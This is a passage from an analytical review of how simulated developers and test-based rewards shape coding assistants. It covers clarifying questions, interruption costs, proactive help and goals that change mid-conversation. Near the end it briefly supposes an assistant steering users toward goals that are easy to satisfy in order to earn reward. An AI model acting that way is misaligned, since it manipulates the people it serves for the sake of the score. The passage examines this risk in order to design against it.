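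Newer models do far better. In December 2026, the top score on the public ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, was 79.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% on the same ranking, compared with 24% in the original study, so the ranking and the study cannot be compared directly. The best current assistants can evidently recognize a gap and ask about it, at least when the respondent always has the answer.

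HiL-Bench also leaves out the details that an assistant most needs to refrain from asking about. Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries or port 8080, or whose answer was in the repository. The code passes only if every remaining gap is filled. In everyday work, many missing details have a sensible default, and asking about each of them would be tiresome.

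### When a question is worth asking

The difference between the two respondents can be put into a short calculation. Let p₀ be the chance that the final code passes the hidden tests if the assistant does not ask a certain question, and p₁ the chance if it asks and gets an answer. The gain is

Δ = p₁ − p₀.

When the terminal reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the expected reward equals the chance of passing, so asking a question changes both by Δ. Any question with Δ above zero is therefore worth asking, however small the gain. If the respondent always answers truthfully, Δ should not be negative for an assistant that uses the answers well, because it can ignore any answer that does not help. In ColBench, the only constraint on asking is the limit of ten rounds.

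Now suppose that the question costs the programmer k, measured on a scale where working code is worth 1. A cost of k = 0.10 means that the programmer would give up ten percentage points of the chance of working code to avoid being asked. The net value of the question is

V = Δ − k,

so it is worth asking only if the gain exceeds k. Take a question that raises the chance of passing from 0.50 to 0.55. The test reward favors asking it, with an expected gain of 0.05. For the programmer, it is worth 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, and the assistant should have kept quiet.

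Real programmers do not always answer, either. If an answer comes with probability q, and the programmer bears the cost of the interruption either way, then

V = qΔ − k.

With q = 0.60, the expected gain shrinks to 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the net value falls to −0.07. The test reward still favors asking because the expected gain is positive. The question would be worth asking only if Δ were above k/q = 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17, which means raising the chance of passing from 0.50 to at least 0.67. If ignoring a question doesn't burden the programmer, the net value is 0.60 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.03. The question is still not worth asking, but the threshold for Δ returns to 0.10.

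Careless answers can remove the gain. Suppose that a considered answer raises the chance of passing to 0.55, as before, but a careless "yes" misleads the assistant and lowers it to 0.40. If a third of the answers are careless, the average gain per answer is ⅔ × 0.05 − ⅓ × 0.10 = 0.

| What the programmer does | Change in the chance of passing | Net value with k = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives a considered answer | +0.05 | −0.05 |
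| Gives a considered answer 60% of the time, otherwise none | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| Answers 60% of the time, with a third of the answers thoughtless | 0 | −0.10 |

The numbers are invented, and with a larger Δ the question would be worth asking in every row. But in training, a ColBench-style simulator produces only the first row, and the reward leaves out the last column. Even with a reward based only on tests, the assistant would learn some caution if the simulator sometimes gave no answer or a careless one.

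Training on tests need not produce an assistant that asks too much, since Zeng and colleagues' assistant learned to show drafts instead. But their penalty for user effort, at most 0.01 per conversation, was too small to have protected a programmer from questions of this kind. A question with a gain of 0.05 would still have a net gain of at least 0.04 after the penalty.

Trinh and colleagues used a different reward, training Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on the quality of its questions instead of its code. A relevant question added 0.3 to the reward, an irrelevant or repeated one subtracted 0.1, and a final bonus equaled the share of gaps that the model had asked about. The model asked better questions on tasks it had not seen and also solved more of them. Training on database tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The evaluation used the same kind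 of prepared answers, so it does not show whether programmers would find the questions worthwhile.

This reward encourages asking even when a question is unlikely to be relevant. In a task with four gaps, a question that hits a new gap earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final bonus, or 0.55 in total, while an irrelevant question loses 0.1. If the question has a chance h of hitting a new gap, its expected reward is 0.55h − 0.1(1 − h), which is positive whenever h is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. An assistant that asked whenever the expected reward was positive could ask five or six irrelevant questions for each relevant one. The reward also doesn't penalize relevant questions, which is reasonable for a benchmark where any unfilled gap makes the task fail, but much less reasonable for a programmer who would have been happy with the default.

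Research on choosing questions has focused on Δ. *Asking What Matters* measures how much each type of missing information affects task success, and uses the results to decide which questions training should reward. *CONTRA* (2026) needs no training. It uses evidence from running code to find the choices that would change the program's behavior, and asks only about those the conversation hasn't settled. It leaves the effect on developers' effort to future work. Both methods should help an assistant avoid questions with no gain, but neither gives a value for k.

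The Aporia study is weak evidence that k can be small. Participants answered far more questions with Aporia than with Claude Code, yet their ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration did not differ significantly. The question format probably helped. Participants in early trials found it too much to write out an answer to every question, so Kasibatla and colleagues switched to yes or no answers with an optional comment. They also found that showing too many questions at once was overwhelming. But 14 participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference in effort. They had also set aside the time and were sitting in front of the tool, whereas a question to a programmer who has left an agent running and gone to lunch delays the work by an hour.

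The burden of answering questions also varies with the job. Many participants said they would prefer Aporia when they were unsure of their goals or the work was critical, and a conventional assistant when their goals were clear or they wanted a small edit done quickly. A single value of k in the reward would therefore be wrong for at least one of these situations.

A question can also be worth more to a programmer than the tests suggest. If u stands for what the programmer gains from thinking about it, including a better grasp of what the code does, the net value becomes

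V = qΔ + u − k.

Participants gave more accurate descriptions after using Aporia, which may be a benefit of this kind. A reward based only on tests omits both u and k, so it can discourage useful questions and encourage tiresome ones. In the library example, asking about damaged books has a Δ of zero, but the question might make a real programmer realize that the library does charge for damage and that the function needs another input.

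## Comparing how they respond to interruptions and unrequested help

How much a question disrupts a programmer depends on what they are doing when it arrives. The simulated developer in ColBench does nothing between messages, so it has no work to lose track of. It also doesn't register how long it has waited or tire after repeated messages. A persona can make it write impatiently, but the assistant's messages still don't interrupt any work.

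ColBench measures time in messages rather than minutes, and its observations contain only text. Two conversations with the same messages and final code therefore earn the same terminal reward, even if every message in one would have interrupted a programmer tracing a bug. The assistant and the simulated programmer also take strict turns, so the assistant never has to decide whether to speak. That decision matters most for proactive assistants, which offer unrequested help.

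### What developers do between messages

*An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recorded the activity that a text-only simulator leaves out. In the study, 1,246 experienced industry developers installed an extension for the VS Code editor and worked on their own projects for three consecutive days. The extension logged about 4.63 million timestamped operations of eight types: edits, copying and pasting, view switches, cursor selections, terminal commands, debugging, accepted code completions and requests to a coding agent.

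A language model wrote a simulated counterpart for each recorded trace (a sequence of operations). It received the developer's job background, experience and main technologies, and had to match the real trace's length and use the same eight types of operation.

Real developers used a wider variety of operations than appeared in the simulated traces, which consisted mainly of editing and navigation. About 40% of the real developers' operations were cursor selections, and about 13% were view switches. Li and colleagues infer that developers spend considerable time reading and inspecting code before they change it. That is plausible, but the 40% is a share of operations, not of time, and the extension appears to count placing the cursor as a selection.

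The gaps between real developers' operations clustered around a tenth of a second and around tens of seconds, which suggests bursts of activity separated by pauses. For simulated developers, the gaps clustered around one second. Real developers also switched between many different pairs of activities, while simulated ones mostly followed an edit with another edit or with navigation.

Li and colleagues give an example of exploratory behavior but no count. A real developer fixing a crash in a login function opened a configuration file and a README, went back, added a check, undid it, wrote a different one, ran the tests and fixed a failure. A simulated developer adding retries to a network request opened the file, made the change, wrote a test and ran it. Because the tasks differ, the two examples only illustrate the contrast. Still, an assistant trained only on traces like the second could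 easily mistake an undone edit or a look at the README for a sign of trouble.

### Training and testing on the two kinds of trace

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from a real trace what the developer was trying to do next. A language model picked out and described stretches of work with a recognizable purpose, and two experts corrected the descriptions. A prediction counted as correct if another model judged that it meant the same as the corrected description.

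Of the seven models that saw only the trace, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 13.6% of its first predictions correct. GPT-5.4 got 6.6% correct, but 35.6% when it could search the repository as an agent. Such agents made an average of 23 tool calls per prediction, which is a long delay for help that needs to be well timed. All of these models now have stronger successors.

According to Li and colleagues, these results suggest that simulated benchmarks overestimate how well assistants predict intent. The evidence for this is weak because the higher scores used for comparison come from other benchmarks with different tasks. Running the same models on the paired simulated traces would be a fairer test.

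Their training experiment is more direct. They trained three small models on simulated traces, on real traces, or on simulated traces followed by real ones, and tested all of them on real traces. The table shows the percentage of first predictions that were correct.

| Training | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4-9B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 2.24 | 1.84 |
| Simulated traces | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.32 |
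| Real traces | 5.84 | 4.93 | 3.76 |
| Simulated, then real traces | 7.63 | 6.52 | 5.21 |

Training on simulated traces alone made all three models slightly worse. For Qwen, the drop was only about four predictions out of 759, so it is safer to conclude that simulated traces didn't help than that they did harm. The gain from real traces was much larger. Simulated traces did help when models trained on them before real ones, though the models in the last row also had more training examples in total, which may explain part of their lead.

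This is evidence about learning to predict intent from traces that a language model wrote. None of the models learned by talking with a simulated developer, as models do in ColBench. The developers also never saw the predictions, so the study can't show when they would have welcomed help.

### When programmers welcomed unrequested help

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared three proactive assistants with an ordinary chat assistant. Each of the 65 students in the study worked in a web-based editor for 20 minutes with the ordinary assistant and 20 minutes with one of the proactive ones. All four assistants ran on GPT-4o. Two of the proactive versions waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and one of these could also preview a change in the student's code. The third, "persistent" version waited only 5 seconds and showed five suggestions at a time instead of three.

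| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed | Participants who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

In the last two rows, the version with previews and the persistent version raised test results by almost the same amount, but far fewer participants preferred the persistent one, which they often called distracting or annoying. A reward based only on tests would score the two versions almost equally despite this difference in preference.

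The experiment doesn't isolate timing, because the persistent version also showed more suggestions and lacked some of the instructions that guided their content. The higher test score also doesn't show that speaking first helped, because only the proactive assistants could see the participant's code.

Pu and colleagues measured disruption more closely in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025). Eighteen computer science students each completed three Python tasks, one with an assistant that responded only to requests and two with proactive assistants. One proactive assistant used its own cursor and status messages to show where it was working. The other changed code or sent messages without these cues. Participants rated how disruptive each assistant was from 1 to 7, and the averages were 1.56 for the assistant that waited for requests, 3.78 for the proactive one with cues and 4.61 for the one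 without them. The difference between the two proactive assistants was not statistically significant.

Tests would have revealed little about this difference either, since participants passed every test in 50 of the 54 task attempts. Their completion times also did not differ significantly between versions.

The proactive assistants intervened 398 times. Participants engaged with 53% of the interventions and ignored or failed to notice 35%. The other 12% were disruptions, in which the participant stopped to look, found the help useless and dismissed or reversed it. Pu and colleagues counted the most disruptions, 18, while participants were implementing a planned feature. But implementation also accounted for 38% of all interactions, which partly explains the high count. Debugging accounted for 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions. When a program has just failed, the programmer probably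 wants help and the assistant has an error message to work from.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied fifteen professional developers who used a proactive assistant in Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains, for five working days on their own projects. The assistant offered advice on code quality after an ambiguous request to the AI, after the developer declined an AI edit, and after a commit. A small notice appeared first, which the developer could open, dismiss or ignore.

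| Moment of the offer | Study | Share of offers that programmers engaged with |
|---|---|---|
| After a multi-line change, such as pasting code | Pu and colleagues | 73% |
| After writing a comment in the code | Pu and colleagues | 69% |
| After running the program | Pu and colleagues | 67% |
| After a commit | Kuo and colleagues | 52% |
| After an ambiguous request to the AI | Kuo and colleagues | 46% |
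| After declining an AI edit | Kuo and colleagues | 31% |

The percentages are not comparable between the studies because the participants, tools and definitions of engagement differ. Within each study, the percentages suggest that people are more open to help just after finishing something. Developers dismissed 62% of the offers made after they declined an edit, and one compared the offers to advertising, even though a rejected edit seems like an obvious sign that the programmer still needs something. A ColBench-style simulator would politely answer such an offer.

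The timing and type of help varied together in Kuo and colleagues' study. The assistant offered to review finished work after a commit, but offered another attempt at the same job after a declined edit, so developers may have been responding to the type of help as much as to its timing. Opening a notice also doesn't mean accepting the advice, and only 27% of participants rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable.

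Some signals that designers used to decide when an assistant should offer help turned out to be misleading. Pu and colleagues' assistants offered help after 30 seconds of inactivity, on the theory that an idle programmer has attention to spare. Participants said they were usually thinking hard at those moments. The assistants also treated a long text selection as a possible request for help, but some participants selected code just to keep their eyes on it. Chen and colleagues treated a pause of only five seconds as a sign that the user was planning and might like suggestions. Pauses of tens of seconds are normal in Li and colleagues' recordings, so an assistant can't learn what a pause means from a simulator that almost never pauses.

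### What an interruption costs

In *Breaking the Flow*, Ma, Huang and Leach (2024) deliberately interrupted 20 computer science students while they wrote, read and reviewed C++ code. The interruptions were pop-up messages and visits from a student or a professor, and participants did not know the interruptions were part of the experiment. When a pop-up invitation from the lead researcher appeared during a code-reading problem, participants took about 164 seconds longer than on a problem without interruptions (standard error 73 seconds). Ma and colleagues subtracted the time taken by visits but don't mention doing so for pop-ups, so the figure may include time spent reading the message.

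The extra time depended heavily on the problem. Interruptions added 230 seconds to the easiest one, more than doubling the time, but only 24 seconds to the hardest, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The results for code review were erratic, and with 20 participants the exact numbers deserve little weight. Participants reported more stress from the visits, but their heart-rate measurements indicated less. A simulator that penalized interruptions based on reported stress would therefore teach an assistant something different from one that used heart rate.

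Other reported recovery times are much longer. In *Programmer Interrupted*, an essay that draws on recordings of about 10,000 programming sessions, Parnin writes that a programmer needs 10 to 15 minutes to start editing again after an interruption. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, report that programmers began coding within a minute in only 10% of those sessions. These figures describe a return to work, which often includes a good deal of reading before the first edit. Some of that reading would have been necessary anyway, so a single pop-up does not account for the whole delay.

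Parnin's essay also lists when programmers least want to be interrupted, including while they are editing code in several places at once, navigating and searching, or working out how data moves through the code. During the last two, a programmer may type nothing for minutes, so an assistant that waits only for a pause in typing could interrupt them then.

### What a simulator would need to teach timing

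Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, propose that an assistant should choose among four actions: notify the developer, ask a question, draft a change or stay silent. It should take the action with the highest value of

E[U | a, s] − k(s, a),

where s is the developer's current situation, a is the action, U is the usefulness of what follows and k is the cost used earlier for questions, which now changes from one moment to the next. If no message is worth its cost, the assistant stays silent.

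Suppose an assistant notices that the library function has no maximum fee, and telling the programmer is worth 0.05 on a scale where working code is worth 1. Interrupting the programmer in the middle of another edit subtracts 0.10, so speaking then is worth −0.05 overall. After the next commit, interrupting subtracts only 0.02, so the same message is worth +0.03. If the programmer fixes the function in both cases, the final code and the test reward are the same.

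Teaching an assistant this difference requires a simulated developer who keeps working while the assistant is silent, and a simulation that tracks the time that passes. Interruptions must affect the developer's later work, for instance by making the developer take longer to resume an edit or forget part of it. The developer must also be able to ignore messages, and become more likely to do so after several useless ones. The reward must account for the developer's lost time.

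In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built part of such a simulator for phone-style apps. Their simulated user has its own goals and moves through the apps screen by screen, while emails and other events arrive at set times. The assistant watches and can either wait or propose a plan, which the user accepts or rejects. The score combines the share of goals achieved with the share of proposals accepted, so useless proposals count against the assistant. But in the paper's formal definition, the user accepts a plan if it seems likely to serve one of the user's goals, regardless of timing, so a good proposal made at a terrible time still counts as a success.

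Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest adapting this approach to programming by giving the simulated developer a role, a workload, other commitments and a tolerance for interruptions. In their example, a payment company announces that it will retire an old interface in two weeks. The assistant should say nothing while the developer handles an unrelated emergency, then mention the retirement once the developer starts changing the checkout code and the automatic tests show warnings. They present no measured results.

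It is hard to estimate k accurately. Recordings like Li and colleagues' could supply realistic activity and pauses, but a recorded developer can't react to the assistant being trained. Kuo and colleagues recorded real reactions, but only to 229 offers. If a designer invents values for k to fill the gap, the assistant will learn to follow the designer's guesses about timing, and a high score with that simulator would be little evidence of how well the training transfers to real programmers.

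Learning from real reactions avoids some of this guesswork. Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, trains its autocomplete model on what users accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

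0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should stay silent whenever p is below 25%. The reward they actually use is more complicated. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing a fifth fewer.

*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a simpler system that uses developers' feedback to adjust the delay before a suggestion. Bui and Evangelopoulos report that acceptance rose from 4.9% to 18.6% in a two-month deployment. Both examples involve short completions that a programmer can judge at a glance. Acceptance is a much poorer guide to how disruptive a design question is, because a programmer may answer it politely and still resent being asked.

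### Programmers who are away while the agent works

In all of the experiments with proactive assistants, the programmer was actively working in the editor. But many coding agents now run for long periods in the background, or start on a schedule or when something in the repository changes. If the programmer is in a meeting, the agent has no edit to interrupt, and its messages can wait in a list until the programmer chooses to read them. The timing of each message would then matter less than it did for autocomplete, and so would a simulator's failure to model time. Bui and Evangelopoulos caution that findings about real-time interruptions may not apply to such messages.

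This is a good argument against copying k from the pop-up experiments, but timing still matters. A programmer who leaves an agent running is often doing other work, and a notification can interrupt that work instead. Someone who supervises five agents may receive five sets of questions. Bui and Evangelopoulos reviewed the public documentation of five widely used coding agents and found no evidence that any of them estimated how disruptive an interruption would be or treated silence as a deliberate choice.

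When the developer is away, an agent also faces a decision that never arises in ColBench. Suppose an agent working overnight discovers that it doesn't know whether the library's maximum fee applies to members. It can stop and wait until morning for an answer, or it can make a choice that is easy to reverse, continue working, and raise the question in the morning along with any others. With a simulated developer who replies at once, asking causes no delay, so the agent has no reason to learn the second approach.

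## Checking whether the simulator lets goals change

A programmer may look at the result of an agent's overnight work and want something else. Some programmers write code precisely because they don't yet know what they want. In ColBench, the simulated programmer's goal can't change, because the hidden information c stays the same throughout the conversation.

### Programming to find out what one wants

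Exploratory programming means writing code to find out what the code should do. Kery and Myers (2017), in *Exploring exploratory programming*, described it as a practice for open-ended tasks, such as prototyping, digital art and data science, in which programmers can't specify a program's behavior in advance and so try out different possibilities in code. Kery, Horvath and Myers found in *Variolite* that data scientists often build the code for a new idea out of the code for the previous one. Taeumel, Rein and Hirschfeld (2021), in *Toward Patterns of Exploratory Programming Practice*, add that developers may understand some requirements only after building a version, when the software is already hard to change.

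Research on AI assistants uses "exploration" in a slightly different sense. Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers work with GitHub Copilot and described two modes. In acceleration mode, programmers already know their next step and use Copilot to write it faster. In exploration mode, they don't yet know how to proceed, so they look through Copilot's suggestions for ideas. In one of the study's examples, a newcomer to data science wants a histogram but doesn't know the plotting library, so she compares several suggestions and runs one. She is exploring how to draw the histogram, but her goal doesn't change. A simulator with a fixed specification can represent her, but not someone who sees the histogram and realizes she was asking the wrong question.

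More recent evidence comes from vibe coding, in which people program mainly by conversation. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, includes rapid prototyping cycles in its definition of the practice. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analyzed about eight and a half hours of video of programmers thinking aloud while working on four projects. Most of the programmers started with a goal, and one had already chosen the login method and a way to make money. Yet in every video, the programmer's ideas grew beyond the original plan. One realized while testing a chat application that it needed a stop button. Another decided to animate a diagram after seeing what the generated code made possible. Four projects are too few to show how common this is, and people performing for an audience may improvise more than they would alone.

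Two other studies suggest that developers commonly use newer tools for exploration. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers often used assistants for exploratory software development. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), coding agents seemed particularly effective for exploration and less clearly useful for acceleration, as Barke and colleagues define those terms.

### What a constant c rules out

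Because c is constant, anything the simulated developer asks for in round 8 was already there in round 1, and a good question could have uncovered it then. The simulator gives the same answer whenever the assistant asks, and an early answer can improve everything the assistant writes afterwards. So asking early is never worse than asking late, as long as questions carry no penalty and the simulator can answer them. Drafting first can work just as well, as it did for Zeng and colleagues' assistant, but only because the draft acts as a question about c when the simulator compares it with its specification and reports the differences.

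In exploratory programming, the goal needs a time index and a rule for how it changes:

cₜ₊₁ ~ G(· | cₜ, oₜ, aₜ),

where G gives the probability of each possible next goal. The assistant's message aₜ, which may contain a draft, now affects what the programmer wants next. A draft can therefore lead the programmer to a goal that no earlier question could have uncovered, because the goal did not exist yet. The tests should check the final code against the goal at the end of the conversation, but researchers write them before it starts.

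A fixed c could represent changing goals if it included the programmer's reaction to every possible draft, but such a c would be a model of a person, and no reference solution contains one. The objection is therefore to using one finished program as both the simulated developer's knowledge and the source of the tests. Wang and colleagues criticize current benchmarks and write that real programming involves evolving goals, but their formula for task alignment still compares the agent's understanding with a single specification that the user intended.

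A simple way to check whether a simulator lets goals change is to run it twice on the same task, show it a different working draft each time, and compare its later requests, leaving out reports of mistakes. If the requests differ only in order or wording across many such pairs, the simulated developer's goal doesn't depend on what it has seen.

### A sales chart that leads to another question

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks for a script that charts monthly sales from a file of orders. The hidden specification is a finished script that leaves out cancelled orders. When the real programmer sees the chart, they notice a dip in January, trace it to refunds, and realize they need to know which products customers return most often.

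Three assistants receive the request. The first asks about the currency, dates, cancelled orders, chart type and file format, then builds a finished script. The second immediately builds a finished script that wrongly includes cancelled orders. The third makes a rough chart with the same mistake and shows it to the programmer before doing anything else.

In this example, which uses invented times, each question takes one minute to answer, a finished script takes ten minutes to build, and a rough chart takes one minute. A table of returns takes five more minutes once the programmer asks for it.

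| Assistant | Reward from the fixed tests, with a simulated developer | Minutes until a real programmer sees a chart | Minutes until they have the table of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks five questions | 1 | 15 | 20 |
| Builds at once | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Builds a cheap draft | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The assistant that writes a quick draft scores 1 in simulation because the simulated developer points out the cancelled orders and the assistant fixes the draft before submitting. It therefore gets the same score on the fixed tests as the assistant that asks five questions. For the real programmer, answering five questions is the slowest approach, and most of the answers describe a chart the programmer no longer needs. If the programmer has a meeting in ten minutes, only the assistant that writes a quick draft can deliver the table of returns in time.

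The fixed tests would also score the real session incorrectly. All three assistants end it with a table of returns, which scores 0 because the tests check for a sales chart. An assistant that ignored the new request and submitted a correct sales chart would score 1.

The size of the draft's advantage depends on the times. If a finished script takes only two minutes, the total is 12 minutes with the five questions, 7 with building at once and 6 with drafting. Building at once is then almost as good as drafting, while the questions still add five minutes. A better question, such as "What do you want to find out from the chart?", could have led straight to returns, but only if the programmer already suspected them. Questions are also more valuable when the first version is hard to undo, such as a change to the structure of a live database.

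This can go into the earlier formula for the value of a question. Let p be the chance that seeing a first version changes the goal so much that the answer no longer matters. If the programmer always replies, the net value is

V = (1 − p)Δ − k.

With a gain of Δ = 0.15 and a penalty of k = 0.10, the question has a net value of 0.05 if the goal never changes and −0.025 if it changes half the time. The net value is zero when p, the probability that the goal changes, is one third. Training with a constant c amounts to assuming that p is zero.

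### Four reasons for a new request

A request late in a conversation doesn't always mean the goal has changed. It can have at least four explanations, which call for different behavior from the assistant.

| Reason for the message | Example | What happened to the goal | Could an early question have uncovered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late disclosure | "I forgot to say, use euros." | Nothing; the programmer knew this at the start | Yes |
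| Correction | "You counted the cancelled orders." | Nothing; someone made a mistake | Often |
| Triggered by an event | "The new export file crashes it. Support both formats." | It grew after something happened | Only if someone foresaw the event |
| Change of mind | "Forget sales. Show me returns by product." | A new goal replaced the old one | No |

The stop button in Sarkar and Drosos's study belongs in the third row, because testing revealed the need for it. The programmer still wanted everything else in the chat application. The sales example is a change of mind, because the programmer drops the original chart.

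It's often unclear from a message's wording which row it belongs to. "Leave out the cancelled orders" could be a late disclosure, a correction, or a decision the programmer made after seeing an implausibly high bar in a chart. The useful test is whether the programmer would have given the same answer at the beginning. Researchers usually can't determine this from a transcript alone, but they can ask participants about likely choices before the work starts and compare the answers with what the participants request later.

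If researchers lump the four reasons together, they may draw the wrong lesson from a session. Sarkar and Drosos describe a user who wanted historical exchange rates over a range of dates but didn't say so. The assistant built a picker for a single date, and the user accepted it. Later the user explicitly asked for a date range in another part of the application, and the new code again fetched only one date. The user had wanted a range all along, and one question at the start could have uncovered this, but the later request might look like a change of mind. Sarkar and Drosos call the influence of earlier output "context momentum". It is an argument against always drafting first, since a draft that is good enough to accept can shape all the work that follows.

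### Changes written in advance

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*) tested whether models can follow a goal that changes during a conversation. They took ordinary benchmark problems and wrote conversations backwards from them. The last user message completes the original problem, so the result can be scored with the original answer or tests. In earlier messages, the user may reveal a missing detail, replace one detail with another, or move to a related task after fully specifying the current one. In the main experiment, each of these three kinds of change occurred twice, giving six changes over up to seven user messages.

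The problems came from school mathematics, database queries, web research and SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the percentage some of the models solved when given the whole problem at once and when the problem emerged through the changing conversation.

| Model | Mathematics, all at once | Mathematics, changing | Coding, all at once | Coding, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 | 80.5 | 86 | 80 |
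| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 | 82.0 | 86 | 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 | 79.5 | 86 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 | 78.5 | 76 | 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 82.0 | 72 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 | 79.5 | 84 | 0 |

The drop in mathematics is large and consistent, and most of it comes from moving between tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 87.5% of the mathematics problems when the conversation only moved between tasks, and 97.0% when the user only replaced details.

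The coding results are harder to interpret. There were only 50 coding tasks, so GPT-5.5's drop from 86% to 80% is three tasks, and Gemini's drop is one. When the user only replaced details, GPT-5.5 scored 90%, slightly better than with the full problem. Tack and colleagues link the zero scores to a limit of 100 tool calls per user message, which GPT-5.1 and several other models used up, mostly on searching the code. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a limit of 200. A zero may therefore reflect the limit more than a failure to understand the change. OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since.

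When the user moved between tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 65% of the database problems. It solved 75% if each message also restated everything the user currently wanted, and 80% if it received the whole problem at once. Losing track of the goal therefore explains much of the drop from 80% to 65%, but not all of it.

Tack and colleagues measured how well assistants follow changes, a useful skill with real programmers, but the assistant's work doesn't affect what the simulated user wants. In the coding tasks, whenever the agent submits its work, the next message comes from a script prepared before the conversation began. The method also checks that details invented for an earlier task don't change the answer to the final one. In the sales example, the programmer asks about returns because of what the chart showed, whereas these researchers start with the question about returns and invent a plausible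 earlier request for a chart.

The changes also fit the four reasons only loosely. Revealing a detail is a late disclosure. Replacing a detail formally changes the goal, but the default wording often presents it as correcting a slip, with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that." Moving to another task comes closest to the sales example, except that no draft prompts it. An assistant trained in these conversations might learn to follow the latest instruction without learning when a draft would help the programmer find a better goal.

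### Goals that take shape during the conversation

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which the assistant's work does matter. A language model breaks a finished piece, such as a story, into specific requirements and arranges them in trees under broader ones. "Includes a tabby cat" might sit below "includes a cat", which sits below "includes a pet". At the start, the simulated user knows only some of the broad requirements. It can ask for "another type of pet" but can't say "cat" until it has discovered that requirement.

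The assistant can help the user discover a requirement by asking about it specifically or by producing something that satisfies it. Related alternatives also help a little. Each undiscovered requirement has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each related alternative counts for 0.25. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6 and the assistant offers a dog and a rabbit. Together they count for 0.5, so the threshold falls to 0.1. One more alternative in the next message exceeds it, and the user begins to sense what they want. The assistant earns one point for each requirement the user discovers and loses up to one point for a long message.

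Kim and colleagues used this simulator to train small models on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. In creative writing, a trained Qwen3-8B reached a discovery score of 45.2 out of 100, compared with 39.0 for the same model when it was only instructed to help users discover their goals. In technical writing, the best trained version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0, about the same as the untrained model's 49.1. Instructions alone lowered Llama's drawing score from 45.6 to 40.0, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. This is expected from the argument about changing goals, but the simulator's rules make such questions fail, so the result doesn't show how real users would respond. Llama's average advantage persisted when other language models ran the simulator. This supports the claim about improvement with other simulators, although they used the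 same kind of requirement trees.

The study with people involved 75 crowdworkers who wrote stories, poems or personal essays. Of those who worked with the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with instructions. If the three groups were equal in size, 84% and 80% are 21 and 20 people out of 25. Kim and colleagues also report higher satisfaction with the writing and less time spent. This is modest evidence of transfer for writing tasks, but the study did not test transfer to programmers.

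The evidence about code comes only from simulated users. Kim and colleagues trained Llama models on creative writing, then tested them on ten pieces of data visualization code, the same kind of work as the sales chart. The best of these models scored 58.8, while a model trained with CollabLLM, mainly to ask clarifying questions, scored 59.4. On ten website components, the best of their models scored 39.0 and the best alternative 37.0. Ten examples of each are too few for either difference to mean much.

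The requirement tree in *DiscoverLLM* never changes. The simulated user discovers more of it but never abandons a branch. *Probing the Design Space* (2025), however, points out that exploratory programmers need to backtrack from dead ends. In the sales example, the simulated user could discover that the chart should have a separate line for refunds, but could not replace the chart with a table of returns.

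Keeping the tree fixed does help prevent an assistant from steering people toward goals that are easy to meet. If the goal could change freely and the reward depended only on meeting the final goal, an assistant could earn more by steering in this way. In the exchange rate example, it would earn full marks for persuading the user that a single date was enough. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over people who start without any direction, and their simulated users can discover only goals they were already disposed to adopt. A more realistic simulator would need some other protection against steering.

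### How much do rare changes of mind matter?

One argument for a fixed specification is that most sessions contain no real change of mind. Kim and colleagues found genuine reversals in only four of their 75 writing conversations (5.3%). Mind changers were also a small minority of SWE-chat sessions. Most of the programmers Sarkar and Drosos observed started with a goal. In *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (2023), themes related to acceleration came up more often than those related to exploration.

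The formula partly supports this defence. If p is 0.05, the question that was worth 0.05 is still worth 0.95 × 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.0425, so an assistant that learned from a simulator with a constant goal would make the right decision about that question in the average session.

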